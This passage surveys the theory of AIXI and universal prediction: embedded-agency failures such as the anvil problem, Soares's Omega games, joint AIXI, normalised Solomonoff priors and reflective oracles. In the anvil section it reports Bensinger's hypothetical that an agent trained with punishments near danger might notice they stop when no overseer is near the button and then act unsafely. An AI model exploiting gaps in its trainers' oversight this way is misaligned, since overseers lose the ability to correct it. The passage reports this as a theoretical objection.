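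Wyeth's other objection is that models in which the agent has no influence cancel out when it compares its actions. Suppose Model 2 has a probability of 0.999 and predicts a reward of 0.5 whatever the agent does. Model 1 has the remaining 0.001 and predicts 0.9 for action A and 0.1 for action B. The expected reward is 0.5004 for A and 0.4996 for B, so the agent chooses A, just as it would if it were certain of Model 1.

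The cancellation is exact for Model 2 but not for Model 3, in which one string of outputs has an effect. For every model that rewards this string, there is one that penalises it. But if the penalising model is even one bit longer, it has only half the weight, and the difference between their weights is still vastly more than the weight of Model 1. Christiano thinks it "outlandishly unlikely" that all these models would cancel out. If the connection to the wire takes thousands of bits to describe, Christiano's argument seems stronger. But nobody has calculated how many bits it takes for a realistic agent, and neither side has a proof.

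### The anvil problem

An agent that accepts Model 1 sees no reason to protect its computer, because in that model its outputs appear on the wire whatever happens to the computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the anvil problem, because the agent might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that AIXI can't foresee its own death. AIXI might expect to go on seeing the laboratory after an anvil crushes its hardware, or to lift heavier objects once its clumsy body is destroyed. Bensinger argues that adding programs that halt to AIXI's hypotheses wouldn't help much, because a program that explains the past and then halts needs extra bits for the halt instruction, and AIXI has never observed anything that would justify them.

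AIXI can represent death at least in part, because its hypotheses include programs that stop producing percepts. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the probability lost to these programs as AIXI's estimate of its own chance of dying. The paper also proves that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state where every reward is zero. Nothing is therefore worse than death if rewards are never negative, but an agent that expects −1 in every future cycle would prefer to die.

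AIXI's estimate of this risk can still be badly wrong. Suppose it starts with equal weight on a safe environment and one that ends with probability 1/2 in every cycle. After it survives ten cycles, the dangerous environment has only 1/1,024 of the safe one's weight, so AIXI puts the chance of dying in the next cycle at about 0.05%, even if the dangerous environment is the real one. The same paper proves that the estimate falls towards zero along the history that AIXI lives through, whatever the true risk. For actions that AIXI hasn't taken, such as dropping the anvil, the estimate may stay high.

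AIXI might also learn about the danger indirectly. If it has watched other cameras break, it may expect a blank image and no reward after its own camera breaks. Its trainers could also give it a small punishment whenever it approaches something dangerous. Bensinger objects that this would only teach AIXI what its trainers consider dangerous. It might notice that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button that delivers them, and then test whether the cliff is safe.

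### AIXItl in a robot

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, described two games in which AIXItl does badly because it is part of the world. In one, AIXItl controls a robot named Rob, which carries cargo worth $1. Another agent, Omega, has cargo worth $100. Omega inspects the memory of Rob's computer and trades only if the first eight registers hold a particular program, which commits Rob to dropping its cargo in the next step and then waiting.

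AIXItl can't make the trade, however large its limits are and however often it plays, because its actions go into a single output register and it can't choose what the other registers contain. A short program written specially for the game gets the $100.

In the other game, Rob and Omega each get 2 points if they cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative Omega, but only after a long calculation that heats up Rob's computer. Omega detects the heat and defects, leaving both with 1 point. Rob could get 2 points per round by avoiding long calculations. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs in every cycle and can't choose to skip them, so its computer always heats up and it gets 1 point.

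Hutter's theorem that AIXItl does at least as well as any policy within its limits doesn't cover these games. The theorem compares policies by their actions, while Omega responds to the contents of Rob's memory or to the heat of its computer. Some commenters suggested redesigning the robot, for example by letting AIXItl choose a whole program as its action. The robot would save a copy of AIXItl, run the program and then restore the copy. This might work in the first game, but the designer would have to know in advance which parts of the robot will matter. If AIXItl could instead overwrite its own code freely, the theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes that the agent keeps running AIXItl.

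Wyeth considers such games unrealistic and points out that people would fail them too. For example, if a doctor demanded a particular brain scan before treating a patient, the patient usually couldn't produce it. Soares replies that an ideal agent should win these games even if people can't.

### What causes these failures?

Bensinger thinks Solomonoff induction is the wrong foundation for an agent because it is "Cartesian", not because it is uncomputable. The term comes from René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who can see the screen and press buttons but isn't inside the game. AIXI considers many hypotheses about what produces its percepts, but none about which physical object does its computing. Bensinger would add "bridge hypotheses" that connect an agent's internal states to physical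 objects, but he had no formal version of them.

An anonymous AIXI specialist replied to Bensinger that an agent can learn what harms it by learning how its percepts depend on its actions, without knowing its own algorithm. Suppose that from cycle 718 on, damage to a robot makes its left arm move whenever AIXI chooses the right. This is another computable environment, and specifying the cycle takes about 10 bits. The specialist added that any agent might drop an anvil on itself before learning that anvils are dangerous, as a child might.

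This reply works for damage that changes AIXI's actions in a computable way, but not for damage that leaves a different incomputable agent in control. If an accident erased AIXI's memory, for example, its later actions would be those of an AIXI that had just started learning. An environment that replaced AIXI's actions with these would generally have no program, so AIXI couldn't include it among its hypotheses.

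Wyeth has proposed a fix for the computable case. Suppose that AIXI chooses to move the right arm, but engineers interfere with its computer and the left arm moves. Ordinary AIXI records "left" as its action. The camera also shows the left arm moving, so AIXI sees no discrepancy. Wyeth's version ignores the recorded action and works out from its past percepts what it would have chosen, which is "right". The camera image is then evidence that interfering with the computer changes the robot's actions. After enough harmless demonstrations, the agent should expect an anvil dropped on its computer to change its actions permanently.

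Wyeth proves that when something corrupts this agent's actions, the agent receives percepts with the same probabilities as an ordinary AIXI in an environment that does the corrupting. If the corruption is computable, this environment is in AIXI's class. The agent therefore learns to avoid damage without any hypothesis in which its computer makes its choices. The application to anvils is less certain than the theorem because it assumes a very good approximation of AIXI and careful training. Wyeth also couldn't prove that such an approximation would seek better hardware when better hardware would help it.

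Demski and Garrabrant, who also worked at MIRI, object instead that the agent has to be much bigger than the world it learns about. They use AIXI's incomputability only as an illustration. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it can't store even one fully detailed model of it. This problem remains when everything is computable, since AIXItl is too slow to finish running a copy of itself.

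Incomputability is the main cause of only the first two failures in this table. Size here includes running time as well as memory.

| Failure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Two AIXIs have no grain of truth about each other | Incomputability |
| AIXI can't predict an AIXI with erased memory | Incomputability |
| An approximation accepts Model 2 and sees no influence for itself | Boundary |
| AIXItl can't write the program that Omega wants to see | Boundary |
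| An agent drops an anvil on its computer | Boundary or lack of experience |
| AIXItl can't stop heating up | Boundary and size |
| AIXItl can't finish simulating itself | Size |

Model 2 belongs with the boundary failures because AIXI only counts influence that passes through its action input. In Model 2, the computer in the box affects the world, but AIXI doesn't treat the computer's outputs as its own choices.

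Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring completely removed the boundary between agent and environment in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a set of bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of being part of the world, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

Removing the boundary also makes it harder to compare actions. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that can take either $5 or $10. Suppose it predicts its own behaviour like any other part of the world and becomes certain that it will take the $5. The probability that it takes the $10 is then zero, so calculating what it would gain by taking the $10 means dividing zero by zero. AIXI doesn't have this problem, because its hypotheses receive the action as input and make a prediction for each possible action.

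## Can AIXI learn its own actions from the ordinary universal prior?

The simplest way to give AIXI a model of itself is to apply Solomonoff's prior M to its actions as well as its percepts. Nobody has shown that the resulting agent learns to predict its own actions, because the way it chooses them is probably outside M's class. The agent may even fail to learn a world that only repeats the agent's last action, because M keeps giving weight to programs that stop. Rescaling M's predictions solves this problem for every deterministic world in AIXI's class, but nobody knows whether it works for noisy worlds.

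### One prior for actions and percepts

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, recalls having this idea years earlier and believing that it solved the problem of AIXI's separation from its world. Wyeth and Hutter later analysed the agent and named it joint AIXI. It treats the history as a single string of alternating actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, and each hypothesis has to account for the whole string. After a history h and an action a, the probability of the percept e is

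M(hae)/M(ha).

Joint AIXI plans with these probabilities in the same way as AIXI, but its hypotheses don't take actions as input. Meulemans and colleagues describe each hypothesis as a single program for both the agent and its environment, whereas AIXI assumes that the two have separate programs.

M(ha) is never zero, because the hypothesis that every bit is a coin flip gives every finite string a nonzero probability. Joint AIXI can therefore always calculate what would follow from an action, even one it is very unlikely to take. This avoids the division by zero in Demski and Garrabrant's example of an agent that is certain it will take the $5.

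### Actions as evidence

In AIXI, only percepts can change the weights of hypotheses. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis ν with prior weight w(ν) has weight w(ν) · ν(ha)/M(ha) after history h and action a. Since ν(ha) includes the probability that ν gave to a, taking an action raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) illustrates the effect with a hypothetical example. A parasite makes its hosts ill and fond of cats. An agent that doesn't know whether it is infected has to decide whether to stroke a kitten. In the example, 20% of agents are infected, and 90% of infected agents and 30% of healthy ones stroke the kitten. Stroking it is worth 1 point and the illness is worth −10.

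| Action | Chance of infection if the action is evidence | Expected points | Chance of infection if it is not | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke the kitten | 43% | −3.3 | 20% | −1 |
| Leave it alone | 3% | −0.3 | 20% | −2 |

An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own action as evidence, so it leaves the kitten alone even though stroking it can't cause an infection. An agent that follows causal decision theory ignores that evidence and strokes the kitten.

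The evidential agent does better in Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. An open box contains $1,000. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so the evidential agent takes only that box and usually gets the million. The causal agent takes both boxes, because its choice can't change their contents, and usually gets $1,000.

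Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways to extend evidential reasoning to many steps. An agent can treat only its next action as evidence, or its whole plan for the future. Joint AIXI treats only its next action as evidence. Wyeth and Hutter call this "somewhat short-sighted" because the agent plans its later actions but doesn't count those plans as evidence.

### Actions from outside the class

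If a program could approximate joint AIXI's policy from below, then the whole history of joint AIXI in a lower semicomputable world would be in M's class, and dominance would apply. But joint AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and Meulemans and colleagues think its policy is probably not lower semicomputable. M's class may therefore not contain the true history, even if the world itself is simple.

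The agent chooses its own actions, so it might only need to predict the percepts that follow. Dominance doesn't guarantee this either, because it limits only the total loss on actions and percepts. If the agent takes 1,000 actions that look like coin flips and the world repeats each one back as a percept, M may lose only 600 bits on the actions but another 400 on the percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about joint AIXI's actions, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary who knows M chooses every action.

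### A world that repeats the last action

In the action-copying world, each reward repeats the action before it, so the history is a string of repeated bits such as 00111100. Hutter asked in the 2005 book, and again in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, whether Solomonoff's predictor learns this simple pattern when no program can generate the bits being repeated.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, showed that M can fail. For some choices of the odd bits, M's probability for the correct even bit never converges to 1. Their proof begins with a string z after which almost all of M's weight is on programs that stop. To build z, choose a number n, start with the empty string, and repeat the following steps:

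1. Approximate M(z0) and M(z1) from below until one of them exceeds 2^−n.
2. Add the other bit to z.

Each added bit excludes more than 2^−n of M's weight. The total weight is at most 1, so fewer than 2^n bits can be added. After that, step 1 runs forever, because both continuations of z have a weight of at most 2^−n.

However, this procedure is a program that prints z and then nothing more. It needs only a few instructions and the number n, so M(z) is at least 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. For n = 30, K(n) is roughly 10 bits. The probability that any bit follows z is then at most about 2^−19, or one in 500,000, times a constant. M assigns the rest to the string ending there.

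Lattimore and colleagues join strings of this kind into an infinite sequence in which M's probability that another bit follows at all gets arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. They then repeat every bit. A fixed number of extra bits turns a program that prints 011 and stops into one that prints 00111 and stops just before the last repetition. Therefore, infinitely often, at least a fixed share of M's weight is on programs that stop immediately before a bit that is easy to predict because it copies the previous one.

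Wyeth and Hutter use the original sequence as the agent's actions and the repeated bits as its rewards. Even if the fixed share were only 1%, M would lose about 0.015 bits each time, and infinitely many such losses add up to an infinite total. AIXI's own mixture ξ has a bounded total loss in this world, so joint AIXI's predictor doesn't dominate ξ. Suwandi (2026) concludes in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that a model trained on whole transcripts of actions and responses can fit them well without predicting well how the world responds to an action.

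The failure is limited. Lattimore and colleagues point out that M's probability for the correct bit stays above some positive constant. Its probability for the wrong bit falls to zero, so M's best guess is eventually always right. Almost all the missing probability goes to the history ending before the next reward arrives, which one can interpret as a persistent fear of death. This could still lead to bad choices if M gave that ending a higher probability after one action than after another.

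The result may also depend on the exact form of the prior. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*) think it holds for some lower semicomputable mixtures that dominate the whole class, but not all.

### Normalised predictions

Normalised M leaves out the programs that stop before the next bit. Lattimore and colleagues prove that this is enough to learn a rule that covers only some of the bits. Suppose a program can always determine whether the rule applies to the next bit and, if so, what that bit should be. If the rule is never broken, the probability that normalised M gives to the bits the rule covers converges to 1, no matter how an adversary chooses the other bits.

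The proof compares the programs that break the rule at the next bit with those that continue correctly. We can run any program, check its output against the rule, and stop it at the first violation. A program that breaks the rule after a history x therefore determines exactly where x ends, and the combined weight of all such programs is at most 2^−K(x), up to a constant factor. Along every infinite sequence, 2^−K(x) becomes negligible compared with M(x), so the weight of the rule-breaking programs does too.

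The claim that 2^−K(x) becomes negligible came from an unpublished result that four logicians sent to Hutter in 2010. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public proof, but their own stronger result implies it.

Wyeth and Hutter apply the theorem to agents. A deterministic world in AIXI's class is computable if it never stops, so its program gives a computable rule for every percept. A joint AIXI that uses normalised M will therefore learn to predict the percepts of every such world, whatever actions it takes. The theorem covers the agent's own actions only if they also follow a computable rule.

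### How fast does it learn?

Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the complexity of the rule limits the total error, meaning the sum of the probabilities given to wrong bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov have shown that it doesn't. Normalised M's total error can be infinite even when the rule is to repeat the previous bit. The error can grow very slowly, however. Their lower bound after N bits is a constant times log N/log log N, which is only about 5 times that constant for a million bits.

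The table compares the predictors in the action-copying world when an adversary chooses the actions.

| Predictor | Does the probability of the true reward converge to 1? | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| M, applied to actions and percepts | Not always | Can be infinite |
| Normalised M, applied to actions and percepts | Yes | Can be infinite |
| AIXI's mixture ξ, with actions as input | Yes | Bounded |

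Bauwens and Kuznetsov give a bound for ξ of about 0.69 times the length of the world's program, plus a constant. For a 20-bit program, the bound is about 14 plus the constant.

An infinite total error means that normalised M can become almost certain that the rule will hold next time and still give a probability of zero to its holding forever. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine someone who gets an extra bit of information every day from a black box. This person may become certain that the sun will one day fail to rise, while growing more and more confident that it will rise tomorrow. The black box has to be very special, since a computable random process would produce such a sequence with probability zero.

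They also prove that the sum of the squared errors is always finite, but their bound on this sum is exponential in the length of the rule's program. They don't know whether an exponential bound is necessary. If each percept depends only on the latest action, and a program can calculate the percept within a fixed time limit, the bound is polynomial.

### Would joint AIXI choose the bad actions?

Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever take the actions that defeat M. If a computable policy, even one that used coin flips, acted in a computable world, the resulting history would fall within M's class, and M's predictions would converge with probability 1. Only an incomputable policy could reliably defeat M in such a world. Joint AIXI's policy may well be incomputable, but that doesn't mean it would pick the specific actions that leave M's weight on programs that stop.

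In the action-copying world, this seems unlikely. Pressing 1 always gives the higher reward, and an agent that settled on it would produce a string of ones, which M learns easily. To produce a bad sequence, joint AIXI would have to give up rewards forever. This argument is not a proof, and it doesn't apply to a world that shows the agent its last action but always gives the same reward.

The question is also open for noisy worlds, such as one where the reward matches the action only 90% of the time. The proof for normalised M relies on the moment when a program breaks the rule, but in a noisy world no single percept breaks it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the theorem extends to this case. Kusum proves a version, but for a predictor with a reflective oracle rather than the ordinary one.

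### Assuming that the agent and the world are independent

An agent can also model its own actions without treating them as evidence about the world. To do this, it gives each policy π a weight w(π) and each environment ν a weight w(ν), and gives the pair the prior weight w(π) · w(ν). The probability of a history is then the product of two averages, one over policies for the actions and one over environments for the percepts. When we calculate the probability of the next percept, the average over policies cancels, leaving AIXI's mixture ξ, up to a constant factor. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with any prior of this form makes the same choices as an ordinary agent that plans with the environment part alone.

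This independent mixture is lower semicomputable, so it is one of the hypotheses in M. Joint AIXI could therefore find evidence that its actions and its world are unconnected. That doesn't prevent the failure in the action-copying world, because better predictions of the actions can offset M's losses on percepts.

Using independent predictors for actions and percepts also has a drawback. Bauwens (2013), in *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits*, compares the situation to two actors who each learn half the lines of a dialogue but may each have to learn almost the whole play. Bauwens proves that for any pair of lower semicomputable predictors, one for the odd bits and one for the even bits, there is a sequence on which they do worse than M by at least about 0.4 bits per pair. Over 100 cycles of one-bit actions and percepts, the loss is at least about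 41 bits, minus a constant. This loss doesn't occur if the joint distribution is computable, because it then splits exactly into two computable parts.

Wyeth and Hutter suggest a third mixture, which keeps all of M's joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on percepts. M and the independent mixture are both among its hypotheses, so its total loss on percepts exceeds that of either one by at most a constant, whatever the actions. But an agent using this mixture wouldn't learn about its world from its own choices the way joint AIXI does, because its choice of action no longer changes the weights.

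## How do reflective oracles make a predictor describable to itself?

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that use the device themselves. With such an oracle, a universal predictor has a finite program, and so does a world that reacts to its predictions. A halting oracle, however strong, can't make this work, because a world that does the opposite of what is predicted can use the same oracle. A reflective oracle avoids the problem by answering some questions at random.

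### Why stronger halting oracles don't help

M's predictions are limit computable, so a program with a halting oracle can calculate them to any accuracy. That program is a finite description of M's predictions. But M's contrarian world also has a finite description on a machine with this oracle, because a program can use the oracle to find M's prediction and then output the less likely bit. M's hypotheses are programs without an oracle, so M still can't learn this sequence.

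If we enlarge the hypothesis class to include every program with a halting oracle, the new class contains M's contrarian world. But it also has a new universal mixture, and the halting oracle can't calculate that mixture's predictions. Calculating them would take a second oracle that determines whether programs with the first oracle halt. A program with the second oracle could then contradict the new mixture, and so on. Sterkenburg points out that Putnam's argument and its extension to semicomputable predictions can be repeated at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so no level contains its own universal predictor.

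*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers a less demanding oracle, which returns a program's output if there is one and may return either 0 or 1 if the program runs forever. This oracle never has to detect that a program won't halt. But a program could query the oracle for its own output and then output the opposite. This program always halts, so the oracle has to return its true output, but either answer would be wrong.

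### What a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solved this problem by making the questions about probabilities. Programs may flip coins and consult the oracle. A query names a program T, an input x and a threshold p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p. The oracle must follow these rules:

- If T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the answer is 1, for "yes".
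- If T outputs 0 with a probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is 0, for "no".
- In all other cases, the oracle may answer 0, answer 1, or choose at random with any probabilities.

T runs with the same oracle, so the oracle's answers have to be correct about programs whose behaviour depends on those answers. When the oracle answers at random, it makes a new random choice for each query.

Suppose T always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle answers 1 for every threshold below 0.7 and 0 for every threshold above it. A program can approximate the probability by querying 1/2, then 3/4, then 5/8, halving the possible range each time. Ten queries determine the probability to within 0.001. However, queries can't always determine whether the probability is exactly 0.7, because at that threshold the oracle may answer 1, as it does for lower thresholds, or 0, as it does for higher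 ones.

### A program that contradicts the oracle

Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program T include its own text in a query to the oracle. Suppose T queries the oracle about whether T will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, then T outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

If q were less than 1/2, T would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. That would make q equal to 1, a contradiction. If q were more than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, also a contradiction. The only consistent value is q = 1/2. T then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at this threshold the oracle can answer at random.

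The oracle can't handle every such program by flipping a fair coin. The table shows which values of q are consistent for two variations.

| What the program does with the answer | Threshold | Consistent values of q |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the opposite | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Outputs the opposite | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Outputs the answer itself | 1/2 | 0, 1/2 or 1 |

In the last row, the oracle can make either answer true by giving it. There is therefore more than one reflective oracle.

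### Why a reflective oracle exists

For any proposed q, the rules determine which values the oracle may use. For the program in the first row, they require the value 1 if q is below 1/2 and the value 0 if q is above 1/2, and they allow any value from 0 to 1 if q is exactly 1/2. The oracle is consistent only if q is itself one of the allowed values, so q must be 1/2.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano apply the same idea to all queries at once. They start with an infinite table that lists two kinds of probabilities: the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the probability that each program outputs 1. A program that is partway through its calculation has an entry of its own. They then revise the table as follows:

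1. For each query, compare the program's listed probability with the threshold. The new entry is 1 if the probability is higher, 0 if it is lower, and any value from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
2. For each program, look one step ahead. If the program halts with output 1 or 0, the new entry is that output. If it flips a coin or consults the oracle, the new entry is the average of the entries for the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

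A table that is one of its own revisions describes a reflective oracle. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinite tables in 1952, guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem requires that the average of any two allowed revisions is also allowed, so the oracle has to be able to answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. If it could only choose between 0 and 1 in that case, the average of those two answers, 1/2, would not be allowed, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

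The proof establishes that a suitable table exists but gives no method for finding it.

### Programs that never answer

A program that loops forever has no output to determine its entry in the table, so more than one value may be consistent with the rules. More generally, suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The rules require the answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5.

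Between these thresholds, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) lets the oracle answer in any way. Wyeth and colleagues require the oracle to switch from 1 to 0 at a single cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.42, we treat the program as outputting 1 with probability 0.42 and 0 with probability 0.58, so the oracle has divided the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. Solomonoff normalization would preserve the ratio of 0.3 to 0.5 by rescaling them to 0.375 and 0.625, but the oracle doesn't have to preserve it.

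A reflective oracle doesn't need to determine which programs halt. Suppose a test program runs another program and outputs 1 if that program halts. If the other program halts, the oracle must answer 1 for every threshold below 1. If it never halts, the oracle may also answer 1, so an answer of 1 doesn't show whether the program halts. Leike and colleagues prove that no single method for determining which programs halt works with every reflective oracle.

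The reflective oracle also turns every program into a true measure by filling in the missing probability. Unlike Levin's class, this hypothesis class therefore doesn't need semimeasures, and we can list all of it by listing all programs.

### Building the predictor

In the reflective version of Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis is a program that takes the history so far as input and outputs the next bit. The oracle fills in any missing probability. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor build a predictor from these hypotheses that takes a history x and repeats three steps until it outputs a bit:

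1. Choose a hypothesis at random according to the prior weights.
2. Use the oracle to find the probability that this hypothesis gives to x. Accept the hypothesis with this probability, and otherwise go back to step 1.
3. Output a bit with the probabilities that the accepted hypothesis gives.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a fair coin with weight 2/3 and a source that always outputs 1 with weight 1/3, and the history is 11. The predictor chooses and accepts the fair coin with probability 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/6, and the other source with probability 1/3. The second is twice as likely, so among accepted hypotheses the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. The next bit is therefore 1 with probability 1/3 · 1/2 + 2/3 = 5/6. Solomonoff's method of weighting and dividing gives the same result.

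This procedure still halts with probability 1 when all the hypotheses are included, because the fair coin gives every history a positive probability. The procedure is itself an oracle program that takes a history and outputs a bit, so it is one of its own hypotheses.

This version requires prior weights that a program can calculate to any accuracy, which excludes the usual weights 2^−K(ν), because a program can only approximate them from below. Wyeth and colleagues handle these weights with a program Q that refers to itself. Let R(x) be the probability that Q gives to the history x after the oracle has filled in any missing probability. Given x, Q outputs the bit b with probability

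Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(xb) / R(x), summed over all hypotheses ν in the class.

K(ν) is now the length of the shortest program with the oracle that produces ν. Q approximates the sum from below and finds R(x) by querying the oracle about Q's behaviour on shorter histories. Q therefore never has to run a copy of itself, which could make a computable predictor loop forever when it simulates its own world.

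The probabilities for the two bits may add up to less than 1, and the oracle then raises one or both of them. Multiplying by R(x) gives

R(xb) ≥ R(x) · Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(xb) / R(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(xb).

R therefore dominates every hypothesis in the class, and its total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis ν by at most K(ν) bits. R is also in the class, because Q is a program with access to the oracle. If Q is 3,000 bits long, the hypothesis that the data come from R has a weight of at least 2^−3000. In the discussion of the forum post *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, one participant reports having written a reflective Solomonoff predictor in Haskell.

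M also belongs to its own class, but the programs in that class can't calculate M's predictions, whereas the programs in R's class can calculate R's to any accuracy. R's total loss never exceeds M's by more than a constant, because the construction of Q also works with M(xb) in place of the sum, which gives a hypothesis in R's class that dominates M.

### The contrarian world has a finite description

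R's contrarian world queries the oracle on whether R assigns a probability above 1/2 to the next bit being 1, and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If Q takes 3,000 bits and the other instructions take 100, the description length of this world is at most 3,100 bits.

When R's prediction is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and the world's output is then random too. To see how R reaches this prediction, suppose it starts with weight 0.1 on the contrarian world, and its other hypotheses together always assign probability 0.8 to the next bit being 1.

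| Step | Weight of the contrarian world | R's probability of a 1 | World's probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

In the first two steps, R assigns a probability above 1/2 to a 1 whatever the contrarian hypothesis predicts, so the world outputs 0. The contrarian hypothesis predicts 0 with probability 1 both times, so its weight rises. In the third step, the other hypotheses contribute only 0.21 to R's probability of a 1. If R's probability were above 1/2, the contrarian hypothesis would contribute nothing and the total would be 0.21. If it were below 1/2, the contrarian hypothesis would contribute its full weight and the total would be about 0.95. Both cases are contradictory, so R's probability must be exactly 1/2.

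Whenever R's prediction is not 1/2, the world outputs the less likely bit with certainty, and R loses more than one bit while the true hypothesis loses none. R's expected total loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most 3,100 bits, so this happens fewer than 3,100 times on average. From some point on, R predicts exactly 1/2, and the world's probability of outputting a 1 converges to 1/2 as well.

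R's log loss in this world is no lower than M's in its own contrarian world, and both are at least one bit per step. But R's class contains the true world, and R's predictions converge to the true probabilities because this world becomes a sequence of fair coin flips.

### Hypotheses that refer to the predictor's forecasts

With a reflective oracle, a hypothesis can use R's forecasts as if they were a built-in instruction, as in "Follow R's forecasts, but never go above 0.99." Kusum considers every hypothesis that a program could calculate if it could look up R's forecasts for any history, to any accuracy. If the shortest such program for a hypothesis has L bits, R's total log loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most L + C bits. The constant C is the same for all these hypotheses and covers the instructions for calculating R's forecasts with the oracle, so a reference to R adds only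 a fixed number of bits.

This theorem doesn't cover the exact contrarian world, because a program that can look up forecasts only to some accuracy can't always determine whether a forecast is above 1/2. The exact contrarian's program has to consult the oracle directly. The theorem does cover a contrarian whose probability of outputting 1 falls steadily from 1 to 0 as R's forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

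Kusum also shows that one can choose a universal predictor whose forecasts are enough to calculate every hypothesis in the class. The construction changes R's forecasts after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, and each changed forecast stores one forecast of one hypothesis. If the stored forecast is 0.6, the new predictor gives a probability of 1/3 + 0.6/3, or about 0.533, and reversing the calculation recovers 0.6. Any sequence of data begins with at most one of these histories, so at most one forecast changes, which adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the total loss. It remains open whether R's own forecasts are also enough to calculate every hypothesis.

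### Rules that cover only part of the data

A rule may restrict some predictions without describing the whole world. Suppose we know that a 1 is followed by another 1 with probability at least 0.6, but we know nothing about what follows a 0. Kusum calls such a rule an incomplete model. It gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each next bit, and a program must be able to calculate both.

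To show that R learns these rules, Kusum compares R with a corrected version that uses R's forecast if it is within the limits and the nearest limit otherwise. If R gives a probability of 0.45 after a 1, the corrected version gives 0.6. This correction saves about 0.065 bits on average when the true probability is 0.6, and more when it is higher.

A program can calculate the corrected version from R's forecasts and the rule, so the corrected version's total advantage over R is limited. If the limit is 100 bits, R makes forecasts this low after a 1 at most about 1,530 times on average. In general, the expected sum of the squared distances between R's forecasts and the allowed range is at most ½ · ln 2 · (L + C), where L is now the length of the rule's program. This bound has the same form as Hutter's bound for M, but it also holds for incomputable data sources that obey the rule.

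These results also cover the action-copying world, even when an adversary chooses the actions. We can compare R with a hypothesis that uses R's forecasts for the actions and assigns probability 1 to the correct rewards. Both have the same loss on the actions, so R's total loss on the rewards is at most L + C. The total error of normalised M, however, can be infinite in this world. The same comparison doesn't work for M because M's class doesn't contain the hypothesis that combines M's own forecasts for the actions with the correct rewards.

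The rule can also be noisy. If each reward matches the action with probability 0.9, R's reward forecasts converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1.

R's forecasts are also calibrated on every sequence, whether or not its class contains the true world. If R keeps making forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7, the proportion followed by a 1 will eventually fall within that range or arbitrarily close to it. The exact theorem gives less weight to forecasts near the ends of the range. R therefore avoids at least one of the problems that Demski and Garrabrant listed for agents whose hypotheses exclude the true world.

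### Computing, choosing and sharing the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability of each answer the oracle might give to a query about that program's own output, and then output the less likely answer. Its output would be certain, so the oracle would have to give the same answer every time, and that answer would be wrong.

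However, Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their method lists all possible queries and builds up the oracle in stages:

1. At stage k, choose a probability of answering 1 for each of the first k queries, in steps of 2^−k.
2. Run the programs in these queries for up to k steps each, using the chosen probabilities. Reject the choices if they already break the oracle's rules.
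3. If the choices pass, refine them and add the next query. If no refinement passes, go back and try different choices.

Since a reflective oracle exists, at least one series of choices never fails. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the method changes its choices for any given stage only finitely many times, and the probabilities therefore converge.

With this oracle, R's forecasts are limit computable, like M's predictions, so R can describe itself without being higher than M in the arithmetical hierarchy. But R is no easier to use in practice than M, because Putnam's argument still applies to any computable approximation of R.

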